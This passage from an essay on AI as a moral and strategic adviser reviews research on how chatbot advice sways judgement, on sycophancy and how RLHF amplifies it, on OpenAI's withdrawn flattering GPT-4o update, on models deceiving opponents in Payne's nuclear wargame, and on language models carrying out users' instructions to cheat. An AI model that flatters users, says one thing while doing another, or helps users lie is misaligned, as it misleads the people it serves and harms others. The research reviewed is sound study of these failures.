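Giubilini and Savulescu propose that a panel of moral experts set limits on the software's advice, so that it never recommends killing or stealing. They admit that either can be right in rare cases, but say that users would then be no worse off than without the software. In an epidemic, however, people may disagree about the limits. If a doctor moves a ventilator from one patient to another, it is a moral question whether the doctor has killed the first patient, and the experts would have answered it for every user.

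### An assistant that asks questions

Lara and Deckers (2019) object in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that such an advisor leaves its user too passive. The minister could accept the ranking without understanding how it follows from her values. If the software broke down, her decisions might be little better than before she had it. The software also wouldn't necessarily prompt her to question the values she gave it.

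Their assistant would make her answer first. She says she will publish the address because the public has a right to know. The assistant asks what she means by a right to know, and what evidence she has that publishing addresses brings more people in for tests. It points out that last month she refused to name a bank where forty people fell ill, and asks what makes the hostel different. It also warns her that she has slept only four hours. She may still publish, but she will first have to look for a reason that covers both cases.

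Besides asking questions, Lara and Deckers's assistant would supply facts, explain fallacies, describe the main positions in moral philosophy, and advise on how to carry out the decision. They want it to favour no moral theory, which is hard to achieve. In one of their sample questions, the assistant asks whether the user knows that a value is uncommon, which puts pressure on anyone with an unusual view. *AI Moral Enhancement* also observes that checking whether a judgement is ethically plausible brings in some moral content. If the assistant questioned only the case for publishing, the minister could decide to keep the address secret and believe that she had reached that decision by herself.

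Much simpler software can also widen someone's view. Lara and Deckers describe an older teaching program about Dax Cowart, who suffered terrible burns and asked his doctors to stop treating him. Users watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother, and periodically had to decide again whether the doctors should let him die. Similar software could let a minister hear from a resident, a neighbour and a nurse.

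Forethought's reflection coach falls between the two designs. Like the moral advisor, it builds a picture of the user's values, in this case from journals, voice notes and conversations. It leaves the conclusion to her, as the Socratic assistant does, but it talks less. It does most of its thinking silently and speaks when it guesses that a remark would help. After ten minutes, the coach might observe that the minister has mentioned the newspapers four times and the residents once. It might ask whether she wants to publish or only thinks that a decisive minister should want to. They could then agree to revisit the decision in a month.

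Forethought's test of whether users later endorse their decisions works less well for moral questions, because a minister can still endorse a decision that harmed other people. An AI coach that learns from its users' ratings may also end up approving whatever they did.

### How moral advice changes judgements

Experiments on moral advice have mostly used ordinary chatbots. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. They started a new conversation each time and varied the wording. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it, and they kept three of each.

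The researchers then showed each participant one of ChatGPT's answers with a version of the trolley problem. In one version, the participant could switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five was to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. The advice shifted people's judgements in both versions, and it reversed the majority's view on pushing the stranger. It had about the same effect when the researchers attributed it to a moral advisor and didn't mention ChatGPT.

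Most participants didn't notice this influence. Eighty per cent said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but the judgements they said they would have made still differed depending on the advice they had read. Seventy-nine per cent considered themselves more ethical than the other participants.

Krügel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT corrupts its users' moral judgement. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that people's answers depended partly on which advice they were randomly assigned. They recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly identify both the advice and its source, and these people may have been unusually attentive. The experiment also lacked a group that received no advice, so it can't show how far anyone moved from their own view.

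ChatGPT has changed a great deal since 2022, and more consistent advice would remove part of the problem. But consistent advice can still push everyone in one direction, and an update can change that direction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on the same two dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study in which military cadets received advice from an AI, also found that moral judgements could be swayed. It tested only one kind of trade-off and left open whether repeated advice would lead people to adopt the advisor's values.

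### Good writing and moral understanding

People often rate AI's moral advice highly. In an experiment described in *Scientific American*, Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 people to rate advice from GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults who didn't know the source also preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations to ones written by people.

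Such ratings may reflect writing style more than moral quality. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* notes that the human answers in the second experiment came from undergraduates, and attributes GPT-4's apparent superiority to its style. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* partly controlled for style by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies first. The raters' expertise may matter too. In *The AI Ethicist* (2023), Terwiesch and Meincke found that people recruited online chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's about 60 per cent of the time, while business students and a panel of experts had no clear preference.

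Researchers learn more by changing the question and seeing how this affects the answer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with people on realistic dilemmas. In the first study described in their preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, they compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans, using 22 dilemmas.

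The models had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they more often preferred doing nothing to acting. Most of them, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might answer "no" both when the minister asks whether she should publish the address and when she asks whether she should keep it secret. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, both biases persisted in more realistic dilemmas. 404 Media reports that the biases may come from the later stages of training, when companies teach a model to behave as they think a good chatbot should.

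Some of these biases are more serious than others. Many moral theories hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so a preference for inaction isn't always a mistake. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that choosing which biases to remove is itself an ethical decision. But no plausible moral theory makes the right choice depend on whether someone asks if they should publish something or if they should keep it secret. Companies have since replaced the models tested, so a minister would need to repeat the test on whichever model she used.

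*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". This suggests testing for understanding by changing the details of a dilemma. Changing the town's name in the hostel dilemma should not affect a model's verdict. But if the residents now ask the minister to publish the address, the verdict should probably change, and the model's explanation should mention their consent. A model that only imitates good moral writing could answer elegantly each time and still fail both tests.

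Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop a similar idea in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (2026). They distinguish moral performance, giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, giving those answers for morally relevant reasons. Like Johnson and colleagues, they recommend testing models on unfamiliar cases. Resemblance to people is weaker evidence of competence, because a model can pick up patterns of judgment from human writing, including any mistakes in them. For example, *A moral Turing test* reports that two older models reproduced a human framing effect, in which people accept a sacrifice more readily when it feels less personal.

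Lara and Deckers doubt that a computer could ever make moral judgements, because it lacks emotional sensitivity. They imagine a man who is happy to eat mussels and finds unknown, mussel-like animals on a beach. He might be moved to stop if the animals spoke as he was about to boil them, but Lara and Deckers expect that a computer would keep treating them as mussels. They wrote this in 2019, and a current language model would very likely treat speech as a reason to stop. That wouldn't show that the model cared about the animals, but the minister needs an advisor to notice what matters in her decision, and a model might do that without caring.

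### Taking a moral conclusion on trust

Even if an advisor passed every such test, some philosophers would object if the minister simply believed it. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she accepts this without thinking further. She may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she would struggle to explain it or to tell whether the same reasons apply to wearing leather. Hills argues that acting well means doing the right thing for the right reasons, which requires this understanding.

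In the same way, a minister who keeps the address secret because software recommended it may protect the residents. But she couldn't defend the decision in parliament, and she might not recognise the next case that calls for the same answer.

The argument applies just as much to human advisers, since Eleanor deferred to a friend. It counts against a Catholic who takes a priest's word and a minister who signs whatever an ethics committee recommends. Yet deferring is sometimes admirable. If the minister's brother owned the hostel, she would have good reason to distrust her own judgement and let the committee decide. The residents would also care much more about whether her decision was right than whether she understood why. Lack of understanding therefore seems to be a drawback of deference that other considerations can outweigh.

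An adviser can also reduce this drawback by explaining its reasons until the minister understands the point herself. But ChatGPT gave reasons too, and they moved people towards opposite conclusions. Her ability to judge a new case without the adviser is therefore a better test than her feeling that she understands.

Lara and Deckers also raise a dilemma about machines that supposedly know right from wrong. If people lack that knowledge, they can only trust the machine on blind faith. If they have it, they may lose it by leaving moral judgments to the machine, a loss the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling.

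The first half of the dilemma would also rule out learning from wise people, but pupils can often recognise a good teacher before they know what the teacher knows. Similarly, the minister can compare an adviser's past recommendations with what she came to think after long reflection. Human advisers are easier to judge, though, because she knows how the committee's members live and has seen them admit mistakes, and they have to answer for their advice.

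Moral deskilling is harder to dismiss. In mathematics and programming, people have failed to learn skills when an AI did the work for them, and new officials could fail to learn moral judgement in the same way. It is less clear whether experienced people would lose theirs. People can also use a machine as an excuse for what they already wanted to do, since some find it easier to be dishonest when they delegate the act.

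### Could AI advance philosophy itself?

Some researchers hope AI will do more than help people apply the moral ideas they already have. The AI transition may force governments to decide whether software can suffer, or how much weight to give people who will live centuries from now. Bradford Saad, a philosopher who judged the essay competition AI Impacts reported on, studies the risk that AI agents will cause catastrophes by making philosophical errors.

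Jacob Sparks's *Machines and Moral Judgment*, another prize-winning essay listed by AI Impacts, begins with most major AI companies' explicit goal of creating artificial general intelligence. Such a system could presumably do philosophy, whether or not its makers cared about it. It could produce more arguments in a week than people could read in a lifetime, but people might not be able to tell which ones were good.

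Thane Ruthenis, who won the second prize, thinks the main obstacle to automating philosophy is the lack of a precise definition of philosophy. He defines it as deriving new ontologies, meaning sets of assumptions that divide reality into domains people can study separately. For example, someone had to have the idea that people could study minds without tracking every cell in the brain. Ruthenis also offers a tentative mathematical version of this definition and argues that AI systems would be able to do this kind of thinking.

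David Manley objected that theoretical physicists propose new ontologies too. He thought such proposals belong to physics, rather than the philosophy of physics, if evidence could decide between them, at least in principle. Saad thought the definition captured at best a narrow part of philosophy. The definition also doesn't obviously cover ethics, since the minister can divide up the world well and still not know whether to publish the address.

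Manley's distinction shows why philosophy is so hard to automate. Once evidence can settle a question, researchers tend to treat it as science, which leaves philosophy with the questions evidence can't settle. MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, ran into this problem. A trained ethicist scored the possible responses to each case on four duties, such as respecting a patient's choices and avoiding harm, and marked the right response. The program looked for a rule that explained the ethicist's choices. As *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains, the program needed one answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it could approximate the judgment of the ethicist who trained it.

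In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai suggests that philosophy may be a slow, general method that people use on problems for which they have no special method yet. If researchers understood how it works, they could judge an AI's reasoning without already knowing the right answer. But people have argued about philosophical method for as long as about anything else in philosophy, so they may end up disagreeing about the method instead of the answer.

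Joe Carlsmith considers a related problem in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He distinguishes three kinds of research: work with a clear numerical measure of success, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual work that can't be checked by experiments or formal proofs. He expects conceptual work to be the hardest to evaluate, and hopes that automating experimental research first would help people learn how far to trust AI with conceptual work. This depends on good habits carrying over from questions with checkable answers to questions without them.

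Parts of philosophy can be checked. Software can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and philosophers sometimes agree that a counterexample works. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published cases in which someone has a justified, true belief that doesn't seem to be knowledge. Most philosophers accepted that these cases refuted a common definition of knowledge. A developer could train a model only on texts from before 1963 and see whether it finds similar cases.

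That would test whether AI can refute a theory, and people can agree more easily on whether a theory has been refuted than on whether it is true. Trying to match expert consensus on moral questions is also risky. Lara and Deckers point out that moral progress depends on dissent, and that once-widespread views about slavery are no longer acceptable. Developers who trained a system to match respectable opinion in a slave-owning society would have penalized it for condemning slavery.

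## Why do AI advisors flatter their users?

Training on people's approval can also teach an AI system to be sycophantic, which means telling users what they want to hear. Suppose the health minister stops inviting the regional doctor to meetings because his figures contradict the national model, and asks an assistant whether she was right. A sycophantic assistant says a leader has to keep meetings focused, while a candid one says the doctor may be correct and she should call him. Most people would enjoy the first answer more, and developers train language models partly on which answers people like.

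### How ratings become flattery

Developers call the program that learns to predict people's ratings a reward model. It gives every answer a score r. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The developer trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for departing too far from the original model.

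Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this process does to a small bias among raters. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Suppose every answer is either flattering or candid, and raters choose the flattering one 60 per cent of the time. The formula then gives a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Training looks for the model that maximises

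average reward − w · KL

where KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and w is the weight of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/w) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With w = 0.1, the odds of flattery are multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7. A model that used to flatter one time in ten would now do so more than 86 per cent of the time. With w = 1, the figure would be only 14 per cent.

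The calculation assumes that the reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly, that those preferences fit the logistic formula, and that training reaches the best possible solution. Real training only approximates these conditions. The example also gives every flattering answer one score and every candid answer another, although a candid answer may score higher for accuracy or clarity. If the original model almost never agrees with a user who denies a particular fact, even a large multiplier has little effect.

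Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers also had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, flattery rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Optimising for human approval can therefore make a model more candid when raters prefer correction.

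Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Chatbot users who click the thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias toward agreement is worse in such cases, though they haven't tested this.

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on human ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that an early study found sycophancy in models that had not yet learned from human ratings, but that the result did not hold for OpenAI's models. It attributes part of the disagreement to measurement. Researchers often measure sycophancy by counting how many answers a model changes when a user objects. A model may change its answer because the objection has a strong effect on it or because it was never confident of the answer,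 and later training mostly affects the confidence. The mathematics explains how ratings can amplify flattery, but some of the flattery may be present before a model learns from ratings.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI.

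OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks made a ChatGPT update sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. This is the company's own early assessment, and it can't isolate the effect of the ratings because several things changed at once.

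OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It relied on users' approval, which was unlikely to reveal sycophancy because users tend to like it.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and then restored the earlier version of the model. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

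### Effects on people in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports the most thorough experiments on how flattery affects people. The researchers first measured how often eleven models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Four models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Another language model classified the replies, and the researchers checked its classifications against human judgements. They counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved.

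| Material | Number of cases | Human approval | Average approval by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writer the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | not compared | 47% |

Stanford (2026) says the models endorsed users 49 per cent more often than people did, but the gap appears to be 49 percentage points. On general advice, the models approved more than twice as often as people did. Even the least sycophantic model was 38 points above the human figure, according to The Decoder. In one example it reports, a person left rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top-voted reply on Reddit explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o's reply supported the person.

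The Reddit figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers selected posts that the community had already condemned. Human approval was therefore zero by design, and any other judge would probably approve of a few. Reddit users may also be harsher than most people, though Cheng and colleagues report that the result held when compared with judgements from online workers.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged at fault in one of four quarrels, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds.

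| After a flattering reply, compared with a critical one | Imagined quarrels | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the conflict | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person. About 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattery. Flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect. Johnson and colleagues count seeking other perspectives among the skills of wisdom, and the flattering assistant seems to have made people do it less.

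People still preferred the flattery. They rated it 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the AI more, and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many called the flattering models "objective", "fair" or "honest". Making the reply sound warmer or more mechanical didn't change its effect on their judgement of the quarrel. Telling them that a person had written it didn't change the effect either, so a label saying "written by AI" is unlikely to protect anyone.

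The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. As a result, the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right. The study also measured only what people intended after one conversation, while the minister might consult her assistant every day.

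### Conversations that may weaken users' judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in ordinary use. The team, from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might weaken users' judgement by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements with the AI's, or leading them to act against their own values.

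A small model first removed conversations with almost no such risk, like technical help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For action, a user who occasionally asks "should I send this now?" is rated mild, while one who hands over many decisions in different parts of life is rated severe. More than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

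Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software. At the severe rate for beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

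These figures measure the potential for harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what people did next. In a few conversations, they could see that some users had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", while others had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories. Flattering agreement was the most common way Claude distorted beliefs, but users usually asked for it, and many made further claims based on each confirmation.

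Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements. But people who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed the mistake. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, but the pattern suggests that asking users again later would catch some bad advice but miss cases where they still believed something false.

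The team also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgement. Choosing the answers that the model scored highest did little to increase or reduce the number of replies that did this. The model was less biased towards such replies than raw thumbs-up ratings would be.

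### What reduces flattery

The most direct remedy is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' bias and return flattery to its original rate of one in ten. They prove that a penalty of the right size keeps flattery from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible. They haven't tested this version in training, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires software that can recognise agreement, which is difficult when the agreement is only implied. It also requires someone to label the belief as false, and nobody can do that when the minister asks whether she treated the doctor fairly.

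Developers can also train on better examples. Anthropic prepared training data on relationship guidance for Claude Opus 4.7. It reports that this model was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on that subject and also improved on others. This is the clearest measured gain from a change in training, though Anthropic tested its own product, and other differences between the two versions may have helped.

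A simpler way to reduce flattery is to change the model's instructions. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses two instructions that anyone could copy. The gentler one is to consider whether a user's claim is correct before agreeing. The stronger one is to treat claims as hypotheses and not to change an answer merely because the user objects. OpenAI says that its emergency change to GPT-4o's instructions quickly removed much of the harm, but it gives no figures, and it still withdrew the update.

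Published rules seem weak without tests to enforce them. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the faulty update. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals wasn't enough without strong tests. The rule still gave outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

Other proposals address the conversation itself. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that an assistant should prompt users to reconsider when they repeatedly ask for reassurance. If the minister asks a third time whether she was right about the doctor, the assistant might ask what the doctor would say. This could help with the part of the problem that remains even with a perfectly candid adviser, since people can hand over their judgement to that adviser too. Anthropic calls reducing sycophancy "necessary but not sufficient"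 for this reason.

### Recent scores and the risk of contrariness

Newer models appear to flatter less, but most of the evidence comes from their makers. Anthropic examined conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison 2026). In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports its safety tests, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. These figures cannot be compared with the 51 per cent that Cheng and colleagues found on Reddit posts, because the questions and scoring differed.

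The same system card adds a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. Anthropic's test of guidance conversations gave Claude credit for maintaining its position when challenged, which is a virtue only if the position is right. If the minister simply repeats that closing the schools is best, an adviser has no reason to change its mind, though a flatterer would do so anyway. If she reports that a blood survey has cut the estimated death rate by two-thirds, the adviser has a good reason, which only a contrary adviser would ignore.

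*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) finds that methods that made models resist unsupported pressure often made them worse at accepting real evidence, even when the researchers trained for both goals together. The two behaviours seem to depend on overlapping parts of the network. The conflict may be smaller when a model can reason at greater length. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that giving in and correcting a mistake look like a single tendency when a model has to cut its reasoning short. With longer replies, the two become distinct and correction becomes the larger effect.

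A test that counts only how often a model gives in can therefore mislead. Suppose a share a of its first answers are right, and users object to all of them. If it abandons a share c of its right answers and corrects a share k of its wrong ones, the objections improve its accuracy when

(1 − a) · k > a · c

For example, if 80 of 100 answers are right, abandoning 5 per cent of the right answers loses four, while correcting 30 per cent of the 20 wrong ones gains six. *Room to Reconsider* recommends reporting both rates.

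The formula works only for questions with right answers, and the minister's quarrel with the doctor doesn't have one. A tester can still describe the quarrel once from her side and once from his. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes tests of this kind in which eleven models supported whichever side the user took in 48 per cent of cases. A model that criticised both sides every time would pass this test, so the tester should also change a fact that matters. If the doctor had leaked his patients' names to a newspaper, a good adviser should become more sympathetic to the minister, whichever of the two was asking.

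## Would an AI strategist be wise or only cunning?

An adviser that never flatters its user may still help her do harm. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to hit whatever target someone has set. He praises it when the target is noble and calls it villainy when the target is bad. Practical wisdom includes cleverness, because good intentions achieve little without skill, but it also requires the good character to choose the right target. Cunning is skill in reaching an end without regard to whether the end or the means is good.

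Suppose the health minister learns that the regional doctor will publish figures next week that contradict the ministry's. She asks an AI system how to keep control of the story. A cunning system tells her to publish first, using a definition of "case" that favours the ministry. It also suggests reminding friendly journalists of a mistake the doctor made years ago and offering his deputy a better job. The plan would probably work for a few weeks.

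A wise system first asks what she will do if the doctor is right. It suggests that their offices compare data before Friday, and that she publish both sets of figures and explain the gap. It also points out that all the other regional doctors will be watching and may stop reporting bad news if she punishes this one.

The wise system considers more people and a longer period than the cunning one, and it questions the goal the minister started with. A test of forecasting can't distinguish the two, because both need to predict how journalists and doctors will behave. A ban on secrecy wouldn't distinguish them either, since a wise adviser might tell the minister to keep the hostel's address secret. If she judges advice by next week's headlines, she will prefer the cunning system.

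### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then stated publicly what it would do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the statement. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to an all-out nuclear attack.

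The models often used their public statements to deceive. Claude's actions matched its statements 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake. At middle levels of escalation, from a nuclear test to a limited strike, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see its recent record but failed to adapt.

| Model | Statements that matched the action | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear attack |
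|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 86% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 79% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 64% | 36% |

The figures for nuclear use may be slightly too high, because Payne counts everything from a limited strike upwards as use, and his scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the simulation's random accidents then escalated.

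The models sometimes pulled back but never offered a concession. Eight of the thirty available actions conceded something, even if only a symbolic gesture, and no model chose any of them. In 6.9 per cent of choices, the models returned all their forces to where they had been before the crisis. Payne reports that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, but most people would call that return a withdrawal.

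The models could also describe their own weaknesses without correcting them. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the same turn. Johnson and colleagues count awareness of one's limits among the skills of wisdom, but that awareness helps little if it doesn't affect the decision.

Time pressure changed GPT-5.2 the most. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

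### From playing a leader to advising one

Payne's rules penalized concessions. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory. Victory depended on territory, and there was no penalty for civilian deaths. In the instructions for one scenario, Payne warned that backing down would drive allies away, and in those for another, he wrote that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. He also described one leader as cunning in that leader's profile.

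Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain everything. This explains the differences between models well, but it doesn't show how much of their shared aggression came from the models themselves, because they all played by the same rules and no people played the game for comparison.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend what a real country should do in each of 151 scenarios, and asked every question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but recommended threatening to use them 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

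Part of the contrast with Payne's results comes from the way the researchers counted. Payne counted games, and each game gave a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of doing so on each turn, it would do so at least once in

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28 per cent

of games lasting sixteen turns, which is about the average length. The models in Payne's simulation did so in 64 to 86 per cent of games. The remaining gap probably reflects the rules, the role and the opponent's provocations. Differences between models can't fully explain it, because GPT-5.2 took part in both studies.

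Payne's simulation is therefore good evidence that language models can be cunning when asked to win, but much weaker evidence of how they would advise a leader. Still, a real leader might describe a crisis much as Payne's instructions did, with a deadline, nervous allies and an enemy who lies. When Jensen and colleagues added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, three of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or use more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Anyone testing an AI adviser should therefore describe the same crisis both calmly and urgently.

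The advice was also inconsistent. When asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. A leader who asked only once wouldn't see this inconsistency. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they can't say whether experts would have been more restrained or more consistent.

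The fixed list of answers may have kept the models from giving some better advice. In a small follow-up, they could reject the options and propose their own. They did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, each time proposing conditional cooperation.

### Cheating with an AI's help

Most people who want strategic advice are thinking about money or reputation, and they are often tempted to cheat a little. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what happens when people let a machine cheat for them. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and received one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program report them.

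| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the program | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. Even so, the pattern suggests that people cheat more when they can get a lie without asking for one. The minister could get the cunning plan in the same way. She might never order anyone to smear the doctor, but if she asks only for good headlines, the system will choose how to get them. A wise system would tell her exactly what it planned to do and require her approval before acting.

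Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for a human or an AI agent. In the die-rolling task and a tax-reporting task, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though obeying paid more. The language models carried out roughly 60 to 95 per cent. In the die-rolling task, three of the four models still mostly obeyed when given a general reminder about fairness. Adding a ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's own instructions worked best, but developers can't write a separate ban for every possible lie.

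The models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering made several open models more honest, though only in a narrow set of dilemmas. If this holds more widely, longer reasoning would not necessarily make a model more cunning.

An AI system can also affect people's honesty just by giving advice. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number for money. Most first read a short piece of advice written by another person or by GPT-J, an early language model. Honest reports would average about 3.5. People who read no advice averaged 3.98, and those who read AI advice encouraging lying averaged 4.59. AI advice encouraging honesty made no detectable difference (4.00). Human advice had much the same effects, and telling people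 that an AI had written the advice didn't change their behaviour.

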